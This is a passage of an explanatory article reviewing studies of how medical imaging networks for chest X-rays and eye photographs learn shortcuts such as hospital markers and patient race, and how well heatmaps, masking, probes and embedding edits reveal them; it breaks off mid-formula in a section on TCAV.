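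The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, as expected if they had learned real signs of the disease. They also often added or removed markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. These changes show what a detector could have learned from the data, including differences that a heatmap might miss. But the researchers trained the generators without using the detectors, so the changes alone don't show what the detectors had learned. When they ran the altered scans through the detectors, the predictions reliably switched to the new class. The changes were therefore enough to determine the prediction, but because the lungs and markers had changed together, it wasn't clear which mattered.

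Editing the scans by hand separated these features. The researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative scan, and moved the shoulders of a negative scan to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive scans. DeGrave and colleagues report the output as log odds, the logarithm of the probability of COVID-19 divided by the probability of no COVID-19. The last two columns convert these to probabilities:

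| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scan with the negative scan's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative scan with the positive scan's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | about 1 in a million | just under 50% |
| Negative scan with its shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | about 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

Any edit to a scan might change a network's output, so the researchers compared each of their edits with 1,000 edits that used random patches of the same size. None of the random patches lowered the positive scan's log odds as much as the marker did. For each of the other two edits, only about four in 1,000 random patches raised the log odds more.

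These edits are the paper's strongest evidence that the networks relied on the markers and on the position of the shoulders. But with a cut-off of 50%, none of the three edits would have changed the diagnosis, and the network still rated the positive scan as almost certainly positive with the wrong marker. It must therefore have used other features too, perhaps including the lungs. The random patches show that the marker had an unusually large effect on that scan, but they don't measure how large the effect would be in other patients. Janizek makes a similar point about heatmaps in the Allen School announcement, warning that a system can seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems only become clear over many.

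Some of the performance on outside data could also come from shortcuts. The researchers found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken in both datasets, and the difference in shoulder position also existed in both. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both places, for instance, a network that recognised men would do better than chance in both. An AUROC of 0.76 in a new hospital may therefore overstate how well a network detects signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they infer it from the half of the performance that was lost on outside data and an unmeasured part of the rest.

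### Two heatmaps of the same detector

Better data should give networks fewer such shortcuts to learn. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, retrained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from a British national database with positive and negative scans from 25 hospitals. The best network had an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out scans, 0.78 on scans from Leeds and 0.71 on scans from Granada, Spain. Many of the original papers had reported more than 0.90. Taking positive and negative scans from separate sources probably explains part of this difference, although the British patients and labels may also have made the task harder.

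The researchers then used two methods to make heatmaps of the best network for Leeds patients it had correctly identified as positive. The Grad-CAM heatmaps mostly marked the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The second method, which carried the gradient back to individual pixels, marked similar areas but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. A validator who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmaps might have concluded that the network was using the right organs, and missed the reason to suspect a shortcut.

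The second verdict may be wrong despite its finer detail. Harkness and colleagues name guided backpropagation as one of their methods, and Adebayo and colleagues found that it can outline sharp edges in an image even when the network's weights are random. Wires, tubes and letters all have sharp edges. Harkness and colleagues say only that the highlights "possibly" show what the network relies on, and they did not erase the wires or letters to check. Grad-CAM may have missed a shortcut because its heatmaps are coarse, or the finer method may have highlighted features the network doesn't use.

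Even the marks on the heart have two possible explanations. Technicians usually X-ray standing patients from back to front, but often have to X-ray very ill patients from front to back, which changes the outline of the heart. In the training data, 83% of the positive scans were front-to-back views, compared with 65% of the negative ones. The network also produced more false positives on these views. Harkness and colleagues therefore suggest that it may have used the edges of the heart to recognise the view. This fits the evidence, but patients too ill to stand may also have other lung diseases that look like COVID-19, which would cause false positives even if the network didn't use the view.

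The researchers also cropped the X-rays to a box around the lungs, which removed most annotations, and retrained the three best designs. The AUROC of the best one in Leeds fell from 0.78 to 0.77. They attribute the drop to the loss of shortcuts, but one this small could easily be chance. Retraining also doesn't show what the original network relied on, as with the heart-disease model and its pacemakers. Heatmaps of the cropped scans still marked tubes and wires inside the box.

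### Diagnosing lung disease without the lungs

To test a marker by swapping it, someone must already suspect that networks rely on it. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, used a test that requires knowing only where the evidence for a disease should be. They hid that region and measured how well networks could still diagnose the disease.

For chest X-rays, they used 93,203 scans from PadChest, one of the Spanish collections in the COVID-19 study. The networks had to detect five conditions: pneumonia, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, air around the lungs, and partial collapse of a lung. The researchers made five versions of every scan:

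- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a rectangular box around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the box around the lungs

The boxes matter because a blacked-out lung still shows its shape. The researchers trained networks with the same design on each version of the scans, then tested every network on all versions.

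Networks trained and tested on the same version of the scans did well even when that version left out the lungs. For fluid around the lungs, the AUROCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93 across the five versions. The lowest AUROC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia with the whole box blacked out. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray had an AUROC of 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for fluid. The outer parts of the scans must therefore contain a lot of information about the diagnosis, not just these three facts.

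This shows that a shortcut was available, but not that a network trained on full images would use it. Tests of such networks on masked images are more relevant. For all five conditions, the networks did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. On the lung-only images, they performed near or below chance for pneumonia, fluid and collapse.

Part of this has an explanation other than spurious features. The heart lies between the lungs, so a doctor can diagnose an enlarged heart with the lungs blacked out. Fluid around the lungs may lie just outside the outline used to mask them. Performance rose a great deal when the researchers kept the whole box around the lungs instead of only the lungs, which suggests that some of the missing evidence was right next to them. A network trained only on full X-rays may also perform poorly on lungs against a black background,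 much as ResNet-50 misclassified a partly masked panda as a soccer ball.

The researchers also enlarged the hidden area step by step. For most conditions, the biggest drop in AUROC came only when they had covered most of the image. For pneumonia, the AUROC stayed above chance until they had covered the whole image. It's hard to see how the corners of an X-ray could contain legitimate evidence of pneumonia.

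To check how much medical evidence was left in the masked images, a radiology resident with five years of experience read 75 images, three for each combination of condition and version. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of disease, and the resident found two. Both were in images with only the lung outline blacked out, and one was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. The networks had apparently used something that a doctor would not use or could not see.

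This result comes from one reader and a small number of images, though. The resident also had trouble with the full images, partly because he did not know which direction the X-ray was taken from, so the masks don't explain every missed case. A sign that a doctor can't see is also not necessarily spurious. The resident's result makes a shortcut more likely, but the masking test can't identify it.

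For this, Sourget and colleagues turned to SHAP, a method that divides an image into regions and scores each by the average change in the output when that region joins different combinations of the others. Averaging over combinations makes it possible to catch a tag that the network can recognise from either of two patches, which removing one token at a time would miss. Suppose the output is 1 when at least one of the two patches is visible and 0 otherwise. Adding the first patch raises the output by 1 if the second is hidden and by 0 if it is visible, so each patch gets a score of

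$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Trying every combination is impossible with many regions, so the researchers limited SHAP to 1,000 evaluations per image. They hid regions by covering them, so the scores may also reflect the network's reaction to the covering.

In a patient with a pacemaker, the SHAP heatmap for an enlarged heart marked both the pacemaker and the heart. A doctor can understand this shortcut, since heart patients often have pacemakers, although pacemakers don't enlarge the heart. A network can use the correct organ and a shortcut together, so a bright spot on that organ doesn't rule out a shortcut. For images without lungs, SHAP marked areas at the image edges where the researchers could see nothing that explained the choice. They suggest that other shortcuts, such as the noise pattern of a particular scanner, might be spread over the whole image,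 and a heatmap of a single image would be unlikely to reveal those.

When the researchers tested all the networks on full images from ChestX-ray14, the ones trained on images without lungs had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63, as expected if they had learned shortcuts specific to PadChest. But the networks trained on the lungs alone did little better, at 0.53 to 0.60. None of the networks trained on masked images were trained on full X-rays, so this test can't separate the effect of a shortcut from the effect of an unfamiliar kind of image.

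### Glaucoma and the size of the optic disc

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, some from patients with glaucoma. Doctors look for this disease in the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. In the middle of the disc is a hollow called the cup, and a cup that takes up a large part of the disc is a sign of glaucoma. The networks had these AUROCs on the version of the photographs they had trained on, and on full photographs from another collection:

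| Training images | Same version | Full photographs, other collection |
|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Only a box around the disc | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Disc blacked out | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Box around the disc blacked out | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The first column looks reassuring because performance was close to chance without the disc and better with only the disc than with the full photograph. If the chest X-ray networks had produced similar results, a validator would have had little reason to suspect them.

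The researchers based their next test on the medical knowledge that the size of the cup relative to the disc indicates glaucoma, but the size of the disc alone does not. They enlarged the area that the mask left visible or hidden, either in the healthy photographs only or in the glaucoma photographs only. The smallest enlargement of the visible area in the glaucoma photographs raised the AUROC of the network trained on the disc alone from 0.78 to 1.0. The disc and cup had not changed, so the network must have responded to the size of the visible area or to the thin ring of retina that now surrounded the disc, neither of which is a sign of glaucoma.

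A heatmap can look the same whether a network relies on the size of the disc or on how much of its width the cup takes up. Suppose one eye has a disc 2 mm wide with a 0.8 mm cup, and another has a disc 1.5 mm wide with a 1.2 mm cup. The cup takes up 40% of the first disc's width and 80% of the second's, so a doctor would worry about the second eye, but a network that relied on size would flag the first. The heatmap would highlight the disc in either case, because both features are located there. Hiding the disc doesn't help either, because this removes both features. In the X-rays, by contrast, the markers and the lungs were in different places, so a heatmap or a mask could separate them.

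The SHAP heatmaps of the eye photographs marked the optic disc, but Sourget and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that the network used the disc correctly. The heatmaps also marked the edges of the eye, where the three cameras used to take the photographs left different traces, such as text or a cropped border.

The enlargement test changes the edge of a mask, so its result may not carry over to the full photographs, which have no mask. The network trained on only the disc may have learned to use size because the black background made it so easy to see, which could also be why it did better than the network trained on full photographs. The test therefore shows reliance on the visible area in the masked version, but gives only grounds for suspicion about the network that a clinic would actually use. Testing that network would require changing the size of the disc in a full photograph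 while keeping the proportions of the cup the same. This would be worth doing because disc size varies between populations, and a network that relied on it could do worse for groups with few patients in the training data. Doctors also tend to misjudge large discs as glaucomatous and small ones as healthy.

The embeddings were also misleading for the eye photographs. The researchers compared the penultimate-layer embeddings of the full and masked versions of each image, using the network trained on full images. They used t-SNE plots and cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For the X-rays, the comparison roughly agreed with the other results. Full images had an average similarity of 0.90 with images without lungs and 0.76 with images of only the lungs.

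For the eye photographs, the similarity was 0.97 without the disc and 0.69 with only the disc. In the t-SNE plot, the full photographs completely overlapped with those that had the disc blacked out. The performance results suggest that the network still used the disc, which was the only region that seemed to matter. Sourget and colleagues explain the overlap by noting that the disc is a small part of the photograph, so a photograph without it has nearly all the same pixels. As in the PCA example with the printed tag, a small change in an embedding can still change the network's answer.

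### Adding a disease to a normal X-ray

Image generators can edit a scan more realistically than covering part of it with a black mask or moving the patient's shoulders in the image by hand. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) present *RoentMod*, a tool that adds a disease to a real X-ray so that a validator can compare a network's output before and after the edit. RoentMod first adds random noise to the scan. A generator trained on chest X-rays then removes the noise in steps, guided by a short text that names the disease. The noise hides only part of the original, so the result still resembles the same patient.

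An edit like this is useful as a test only if it changes the intended feature and little else. A radiologist and a resident examined 800 edited scans without knowing what RoentMod was supposed to have added. They judged 93% of the scans realistic. For six of the eight diseases, they found the disease in 89% to 99% of the scans meant to show it. For the other two, emphysema and small lung nodules, the rates were only 76% and 70%, so the researchers dropped them.

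RoentMod was less successful at keeping the rest of the scan unchanged. When it added fluid inside the lungs (edema), the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the scans, which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes both. But they also saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the scans for each of the other diseases. If a network's score for an enlarged heart rises after RoentMod adds a lung mass, the network may be correctly detecting an enlarged heart that the edit also introduced.

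Cooke and colleagues used the edited scans to test four published networks, which each score many diseases separately. They started with X-rays that had no recorded findings, added one disease and measured how the scores for the other diseases changed. They converted each score to a percentile among that network's scores for the whole collection, because the networks use different scales.

In all four networks, adding one disease changed the scores for others. Adding edema, for example, changed the score for a hernia, a largely unrelated condition. In a network called ElixrB, the scores for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points after the researchers added other diseases. Ark+ had the smallest changes overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 points. The researchers conclude that the networks use signs of any disease as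 a shortcut, so sicker patients get higher scores for every disease.

For unrelated diseases such as a hernia, this is much more direct evidence than a heatmap, because it compares two versions of the same patient's scan. But the percentiles may make the effect look larger than it is in practice. Hernias are rare, so a scan could move from the 20th percentile to the 70th and still score far below the level needed for a diagnosis. The researchers also caution that the edited scans may contain changes too subtle for human readers to see. If the generator leaves faint traces across the whole image, a network might react to those instead of to the disease. One test would be to run scans through RoentMod with a prompt for a normal X-ray, which should leave the scores about the same if such traces have no effect.

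Cooke and colleagues also trained a network on 65,315 real X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and 136,000 synthetic ones made with RoentMod, and compared it with a published network trained only on real scans from the same collection. On held-out scans, the new network's AUROC was higher for all six diseases, with the largest gain for edema, from 0.77 to 0.90. On PadChest, it was higher for five of the six. The new network's scores also changed much less when RoentMod added an unrelated disease to a scan, though this is partly expected because the network had trained on RoentMod's images.

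The training also created a new problem. RoentMod had added only one disease to each synthetic scan, and the network tended to score a disease too low when the patient also had another one. A patient with both pneumonia and a lung mass could get a lower score for each than a patient with only that disease.

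## Chest X-ray models that encode a patient's race

Researchers can't swap race between two patients' X-rays the way DeGrave and colleagues swapped printed markers. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the image alone, a task radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The networks achieved an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

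The researchers found no simple explanation for how the models predicted race. Body-mass index predicted it with an AUROC of only 0.55, and diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Networks trained on scans from a single hospital or type of equipment also predicted race well, so the differences between sources that misled the COVID-19 detectors can't explain the result.

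Heatmaps did little to explain how the models predicted race, because the information is spread over the image. In most cases, a model could predict race from one ninth of an X-ray almost as well as from the whole image. When the researchers covered the regions highlighted in the heatmaps, the AUROC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

Gichoya and colleagues worried that networks built to diagnose disease might use information about a patient's race without anyone noticing, though they write that the ability to predict race is not itself the problem. Earlier work had found that such networks wrongly cleared Black patients more often than White patients, and using race as a shortcut was one possible cause. A network trained to predict race shows that X-rays contain information about race, but not whether a disease network encodes race or whether its diagnoses depend on it.

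### Reading race from a layer that ignores it

To test whether a network encodes a property, researchers usually freeze the network and train a linear probe, which predicts the property from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Gichoya and colleagues could predict race this way from a network trained to detect disease. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) argues that such a result can't establish whether the network uses race.

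A layer with two activations is enough to see why. Let $d$ be 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for one without it, and let $r$ be 1 for a Black patient and 0 for a White patient. The embedding is $(d, r)$, and the output layer has the weights (1, 0):

$$\text{output} = 1 \times d + 0 \times r = d.$$

A probe with weights (0, 1) predicts race without error, but changing $r$ has no effect on the output. If the output weights were (1, 0.5) instead, every Black patient's score would be 0.5 higher. The probe would be just as accurate, and a plot of the layer would look identical, because the two networks differ only in the output layer.

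Real activations usually mix several properties. Suppose the two activations are $d + r$ and $d - r$. Both vary with race, but if the output gives them equal weight, they add up to $2d$ and race cancels out. Checking whether the output ignores every activation that responds to race would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion here, that the output depends on race.

Glocker and colleagues tested the argument on two American collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, with 127,118 and 183,207 X-rays. Their main network looked for 14 conditions and had 1,024 activations in its penultimate layer. They trained probes for race on this network and on three others. On CheXpert, the AUROCs for distinguishing each group from the other two were:

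| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network had not been trained on any X-rays, so it can't have learned race as a shortcut to a diagnosis. But its general-purpose features predicted race as well as the disease network's features did. An AUROC of 0.78 is therefore not evidence that the disease network had learned to recognise race.

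*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) concludes from this similarity that the disease networks learned race as a shortcut only to a minor degree, if at all. That conclusion is too strong. The comparison suggests that training on disease added little information about race to the layer, but the output layer could still use the information that was already there.

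### Colouring the penultimate layer by race

Glocker and colleagues then plotted the embeddings of 3,000 CheXpert patients, 1,000 from each racial group, along the first four PCA components and again with t-SNE. They coloured the points by disease, sex, race and age, and also plotted the network's scores for "no finding" and for fluid around the lungs. If racial groups separated along the same direction as sick and healthy patients, the diagnosis might depend on race.

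The first component separated patients with fluid from those with no finding. Younger patients tended to lie on the "no finding" side, as one would expect, but the researchers saw no obvious pattern for race or sex in any of the plots.

Because small shifts are hard to see, they also compared the groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F_A(x)$ be the share of group $A$ whose position along a component is at most $x$. The test finds the largest gap between two groups' shares:

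$$D = \max_x |F_A(x) - F_B(x)|.$$

This is 0 if the groups have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups really had the same distribution. After correction for the number of tests, the p-values were:

| | No finding / fluid | White / Asian | Asian / Black | Black / White | Male / female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
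| Component 1 | <0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.019 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Component 2 | 0.010 | 1.00 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.25 |
| Component 3 | <0.0001 | 0.024 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Component 4 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Score for "no finding" | <0.0001 | 0.031 | 0.00098 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Score for fluid | <0.0001 | 1.00 | <0.0001 | 0.00025 | 0.24 |

The first row supports the impression from the plots, since the main disease direction differed significantly between only one pair of racial groups. The second row is less reassuring because Black patients differed from both other groups along a component that also differed between the two disease labels, and their scores for fluid differed too.

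A network that uses race could produce these differences, but so could one that responds to differences in how ill the patients were or how accurately their scans were labelled. The p-values also don't measure how large the differences are, since with samples this big, even a small shift can be highly significant.

### Balancing the patients and adding race to the training

Some gaps between groups arise because the patients differ in other ways. In CheXpert, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than patients in the other groups, and 33% of their scans showed fluid, compared with 41% for White patients. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test set, drawing scans with replacement until the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and rates of disease. They also used this balanced set for the plots.

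Each network used one cut-off for all patients, chosen so that the overall false positive rate was 20%. For "no finding", a false positive is a sick patient whom the network labels healthy. In the original CheXpert test set, the false positive rate for Black patients was 23%, and resampling reduced it to 20%. In MIMIC-CXR, it fell from 25% to 21%. Most of the apparent underdiagnosis therefore came from the mix of patients in the test set.

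Resampling did not remove the racial gap in detecting fluid around the lungs. The CheXpert network detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% afterwards. Age and disease rates can't explain this gap, but label errors or the network's reliance on race could.

The researchers also trained a multitask network to predict disease, sex and race from the same penultimate layer. If race helped to predict disease, training on it directly might have improved the diagnoses, but the AUROCs for "no finding" and fluid stayed about the same. A probe on the original network predicted race with an average AUROC about 0.17 lower than the multitask network's. Glocker and colleagues argue that the probe should have done about as well as the multitask network if the original network had already been using race and so had nothing to gain from the extra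 training.

In the multitask network's PCA plots, the first component mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. The racial groups did not differ significantly along the second component. So a layer can encode race strongly while its main disease direction has little to do with race. However, the appearance of race and disease on different components is weaker evidence of their separation than it seems, because PCA components are always at right angles. The diagnoses in question also came from a different network.

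Glocker and colleagues "could not find strong evidence" that the disease networks used race directly or indirectly, and they warn that their plots could miss weak relationships. Their summary is fair, but the gap for fluid is unexplained, so the question remains open.

### When the colours don't separate

In the same study, the probes predicted race with AUROCs of about 0.8, even though the plots showed no visible pattern for it. Someone who saw only the plots might have made the converse error and concluded that the layer didn't encode race. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in networks trained on images and text. Its PCA plots showed no clear pattern for patient characteristics, yet simple classifiers could predict sex and age from the embeddings.

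A probe can distinguish groups that look mixed in a plot because the probe adds up many small differences. Suppose 100 of a layer's 1,024 activations are each 0.2 higher on average for one group, and vary independently within each group with a standard deviation of 1. Each one alone distinguishes the groups with an AUROC of 0.56. Their sum differs by 20 on average between the groups and has a standard deviation of 10 within each group, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. PCA would still leave this sum out of the plot if the layer's other activations varied more.

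Race seems to be spread out in this way. Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* that information about patients was distributed across the whole embedding and that removing selected features did little to hide it.

Sometimes the groups do separate visibly. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* used the same PCA method on a foundation model, a large network trained for general use on chest X-rays. Men and women differed clearly on all four components, and the racial groups differed more than in a network trained on CheXpert. A plot like this is good evidence that the network encodes the attribute. When the plot shows no separation, a validator should train a probe before deciding that the information is absent.

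### Removing race from the embeddings

More recent work alters the embeddings and measures what happens to the predictions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for 24 patient characteristics in six networks, using 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each characteristic $a$, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the embedding $X$ from $a$, and subtracted the prediction:

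$$\tilde{X} = X - \hat{X}(a).$$

For a characteristic with two values, this essentially removes the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on $\tilde{X}$ for each of ten findings and compared its AUROC with that of a classifier trained on $X$.

Probes distinguished Black from White patients with an average AUROC of 0.83, but removing race lowered the AUROC for the findings by only 0.0015. Probes identified sex more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.94, and removing it lowered the AUROC for the findings by less than 0.001. Removing heart failure caused the largest drop, 0.018, although probes detected it less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.77. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding in the patient records explained about half the variation in the drops, and how strongly the characteristic was encoded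 explained very little more.

These results show that a classifier can do without the linear information about race, but not that the original classifier ignored it, because Kim and colleagues trained a new one each time, as Bhave and colleagues did when they excluded patients with pacemakers. AUROC over all patients may also barely change when a classifier uses race. A classifier that added a little to every Black patient's score could have nearly the same AUROC as one that didn't, if race was only weakly related to the finding. The removal was also incomplete, since a small neural network could still predict race from the altered embeddings with an AUROC of 0.91.

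Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, looked at errors in each group instead. They removed sex, race and age together from the embeddings using LEACE, a method that makes the groups' average embeddings equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. They then trained new classifiers and measured how often these gave "no finding" for scans that did have a finding. With embeddings from the network BiomedCLIP, this rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group before removal, and 5.4 points higher afterward. With a second network, RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

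The result for race was inconclusive. The gap between Black and White patients shrank from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval included zero. With RAD-DINO, the gap barely changed, from 10.6 to 9.6 points. The researchers removed three characteristics at once, so even a clear change would not have shown that race was responsible.

Removing race from an embedding can also make an output depend on race. In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of White patients' scans and 16% of Black patients' scans show fluid around the lungs. In the two-number embedding, the average of $d$ would be 0.27 for White patients and 0.16 for Black patients. To make the averages equal, LEACE would raise the first number by 0.11 for every Black patient relative to White patients, so a healthy Black patient would score 0.11 higher than a healthy White patient. The output with weights (1, 0), which ignored race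 before the removal, would now depend on it.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a characteristic is associated with the diagnosis, no method can equalise the groups' averages both overall and within each diagnosis without also destroying the linear evidence for the diagnosis. The paper's X-ray experiment concerned chest tubes, which doctors use to treat air around the lungs. After LEACE, the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A change in predictions after removal therefore doesn't prove that the original network relied on the characteristic, because the removal itself may have caused the change.

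### Equal rankings and unequal error rates

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) also used probes on frozen disease networks, but is less cautious than Glocker and colleagues were. It presents its results under the heading "Algorithmic encoding of attributes leads to fairness gaps". Finding encoding and unequal performance in the same networks isn't enough to show that the encoding causes the unequal performance. Brown and colleagues had a stronger design for testing this, because they deliberately varied how strongly their networks encoded age.

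Kim and colleagues' figures also count against a simple link. Of their six networks, one of the two with the largest drop after race was removed (0.0018) had the smallest performance gap between racial groups, at 0.056. The network with the smallest drop (0.0011) had one of the largest gaps, at 0.083. The drops are so small that their order may not mean much, but removing race also barely changed the average gap, which went from 0.071 to 0.070.

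Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues compared error rates in 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine networks (*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, 2026). Within each of two hospitals, no classifier's AUROC differed significantly by race. But when the same cut-off was used for all patients, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 extra false positives per 100 scans without the finding.

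A model can rely on race and still have equal AUROCs across racial groups. In the two-number example, output weights of (1, 0.5) raise every Black patient's score by the same amount. Black patients keep the same ranking among themselves, so their AUROC doesn't change, but more of their healthy scans can cross the cut-off. Differences in age, illness or the direction of the X-ray could shift the scores in the same way even if the model doesn't use race. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the cut-off for each group before retraining a model, which could reduce the unequal errors even if nobody knows their cause.

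## Artefacts planted in training data: whether explanations reveal them

Nobody knows for certain whether the chest X-ray networks relied on race, so nobody can say whether the plots and probes were right. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting an artefact in the training data and verifying that the trained network relies on it. They can then check whether a heatmap or another kind of explanation would have revealed the fault.

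In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested several kinds of explanation on networks trained on data with planted artefacts. Adebayo had also led the earlier tests on networks with random weights. The paper's motivating example is an engineer who receives a finished network that uses a hospital tag in the X-ray to detect knee arthritis. She doesn't know about the tag, and the researchers asked whether explanations would alert her to the network's reliance on it.

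### Networks that rely on a tag

The networks had three tasks: estimating a young patient's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. The hand task had 12,282 training images in five classes, from infancy to after puberty. The researchers planted a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. Each artefact appeared in only one class. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

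Planting an artefact doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, so they checked each network with a spurious score. They took images without the artefact that the network did not assign to the artefact's class, added the artefact, and counted how often the network now chose that class:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x_{\text{artefact}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer for image $x$, $x_{\text{artefact}}$ is the same image with the artefact added, and $j$ is the class in which the researchers planted it. Suppose a network classifies 200 of 1,000 hand X-rays as "pre-puberty". If adding the tag to the other 800 changes the network's answer to "pre-puberty" for 720 of them, the score is 0.9.

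Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three artefacts in every class. These labels come from an intervention, so they don't depend on the explanations under test.

The thresholds leave out networks that rely moderately on an artefact, which may be more common in practice. The score also counts only changed answers. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the marker on a negative X-ray, the probability of COVID-19 rose greatly but stayed just below 50%, so the spurious score would register no change.

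### Three measures of a heatmap's usefulness

The researchers tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They used SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the random-weight tests, to make three comparisons:

- **Known signal:** They compared a faulty network's heatmaps of images with the artefact to an ideal heatmap that marks only the artefact. A high value means that the method finds an artefact the validator already suspects.
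- **Cause for concern:** They compared the heatmaps of faulty and normal networks for images without the artefact. A high value means that a validator who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** They compared the heatmaps of faulty and normal networks for images with the artefact. A high value means that a normal network can look faulty. A variant compares the normal network's heatmaps to the ideal one.

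They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. For the tag on the hand X-rays, the averages were:

| Measure | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
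| False alarm, against the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods found the tag in faulty networks, and guided backpropagation did best. But the heatmaps of normal networks, which did not use the tag, also resembled the ideal heatmap. For plain gradients, the similarity was only 0.09 higher for faulty networks than for normal ones. On the dog photographs, it was lower for faulty networks (0.71) than for normal ones (0.76). A validator who saw a bright tag in one of these heatmaps would have had little basis for telling whether the network was faulty.

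None of the methods reliably found the blur. For the hand X-rays, the known-signal values were between 0.13 and 0.21. Even if a heatmap had correctly marked the whole background, the validator would still have had to guess which property of the background mattered.

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the heatmaps gave no sign of the tag when the images didn't contain it. The table clearly supports this only for guided backpropagation. The other methods had cause-for-concern values of 0.35 to 0.39, which count as weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the heatmaps of faulty and normal networks looked different. That difference may not have helped the engineer, who has no normal network for comparison. Heatmaps from two normal networks with different random starting points might also differ as much. Comparing pairs of normal networks would show how much of the difference was due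 to the tag.

An artefact can also be present in the test images without the validator knowing about it. The watermark on the horse photographs was an example, so it could show up in the heatmaps. The cause-for-concern measure covers only the harder case, in which the validator has no image with the artefact.

For the easier case, Adebayo and colleagues advise making heatmaps of images that contain the suspected artefact, for the class that the artefact predicts. A heatmap for "post-puberty" might not mark a tag that the network associates with "pre-puberty". They also cite research in which people altered heatmaps without changing the model's predictions.

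### Testing a named concept with TCAV

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, measures a network's sensitivity to a property that the validator has chosen, called a concept. To test for the tag, the validator collects images with tags and images without them, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer. The classifier's weights form a vector $v$, which points in the direction that distinguishes tagged images. For each image, TCAV then calculates

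$$S_k = \nabla_h f_k(h) \cdot v,$$

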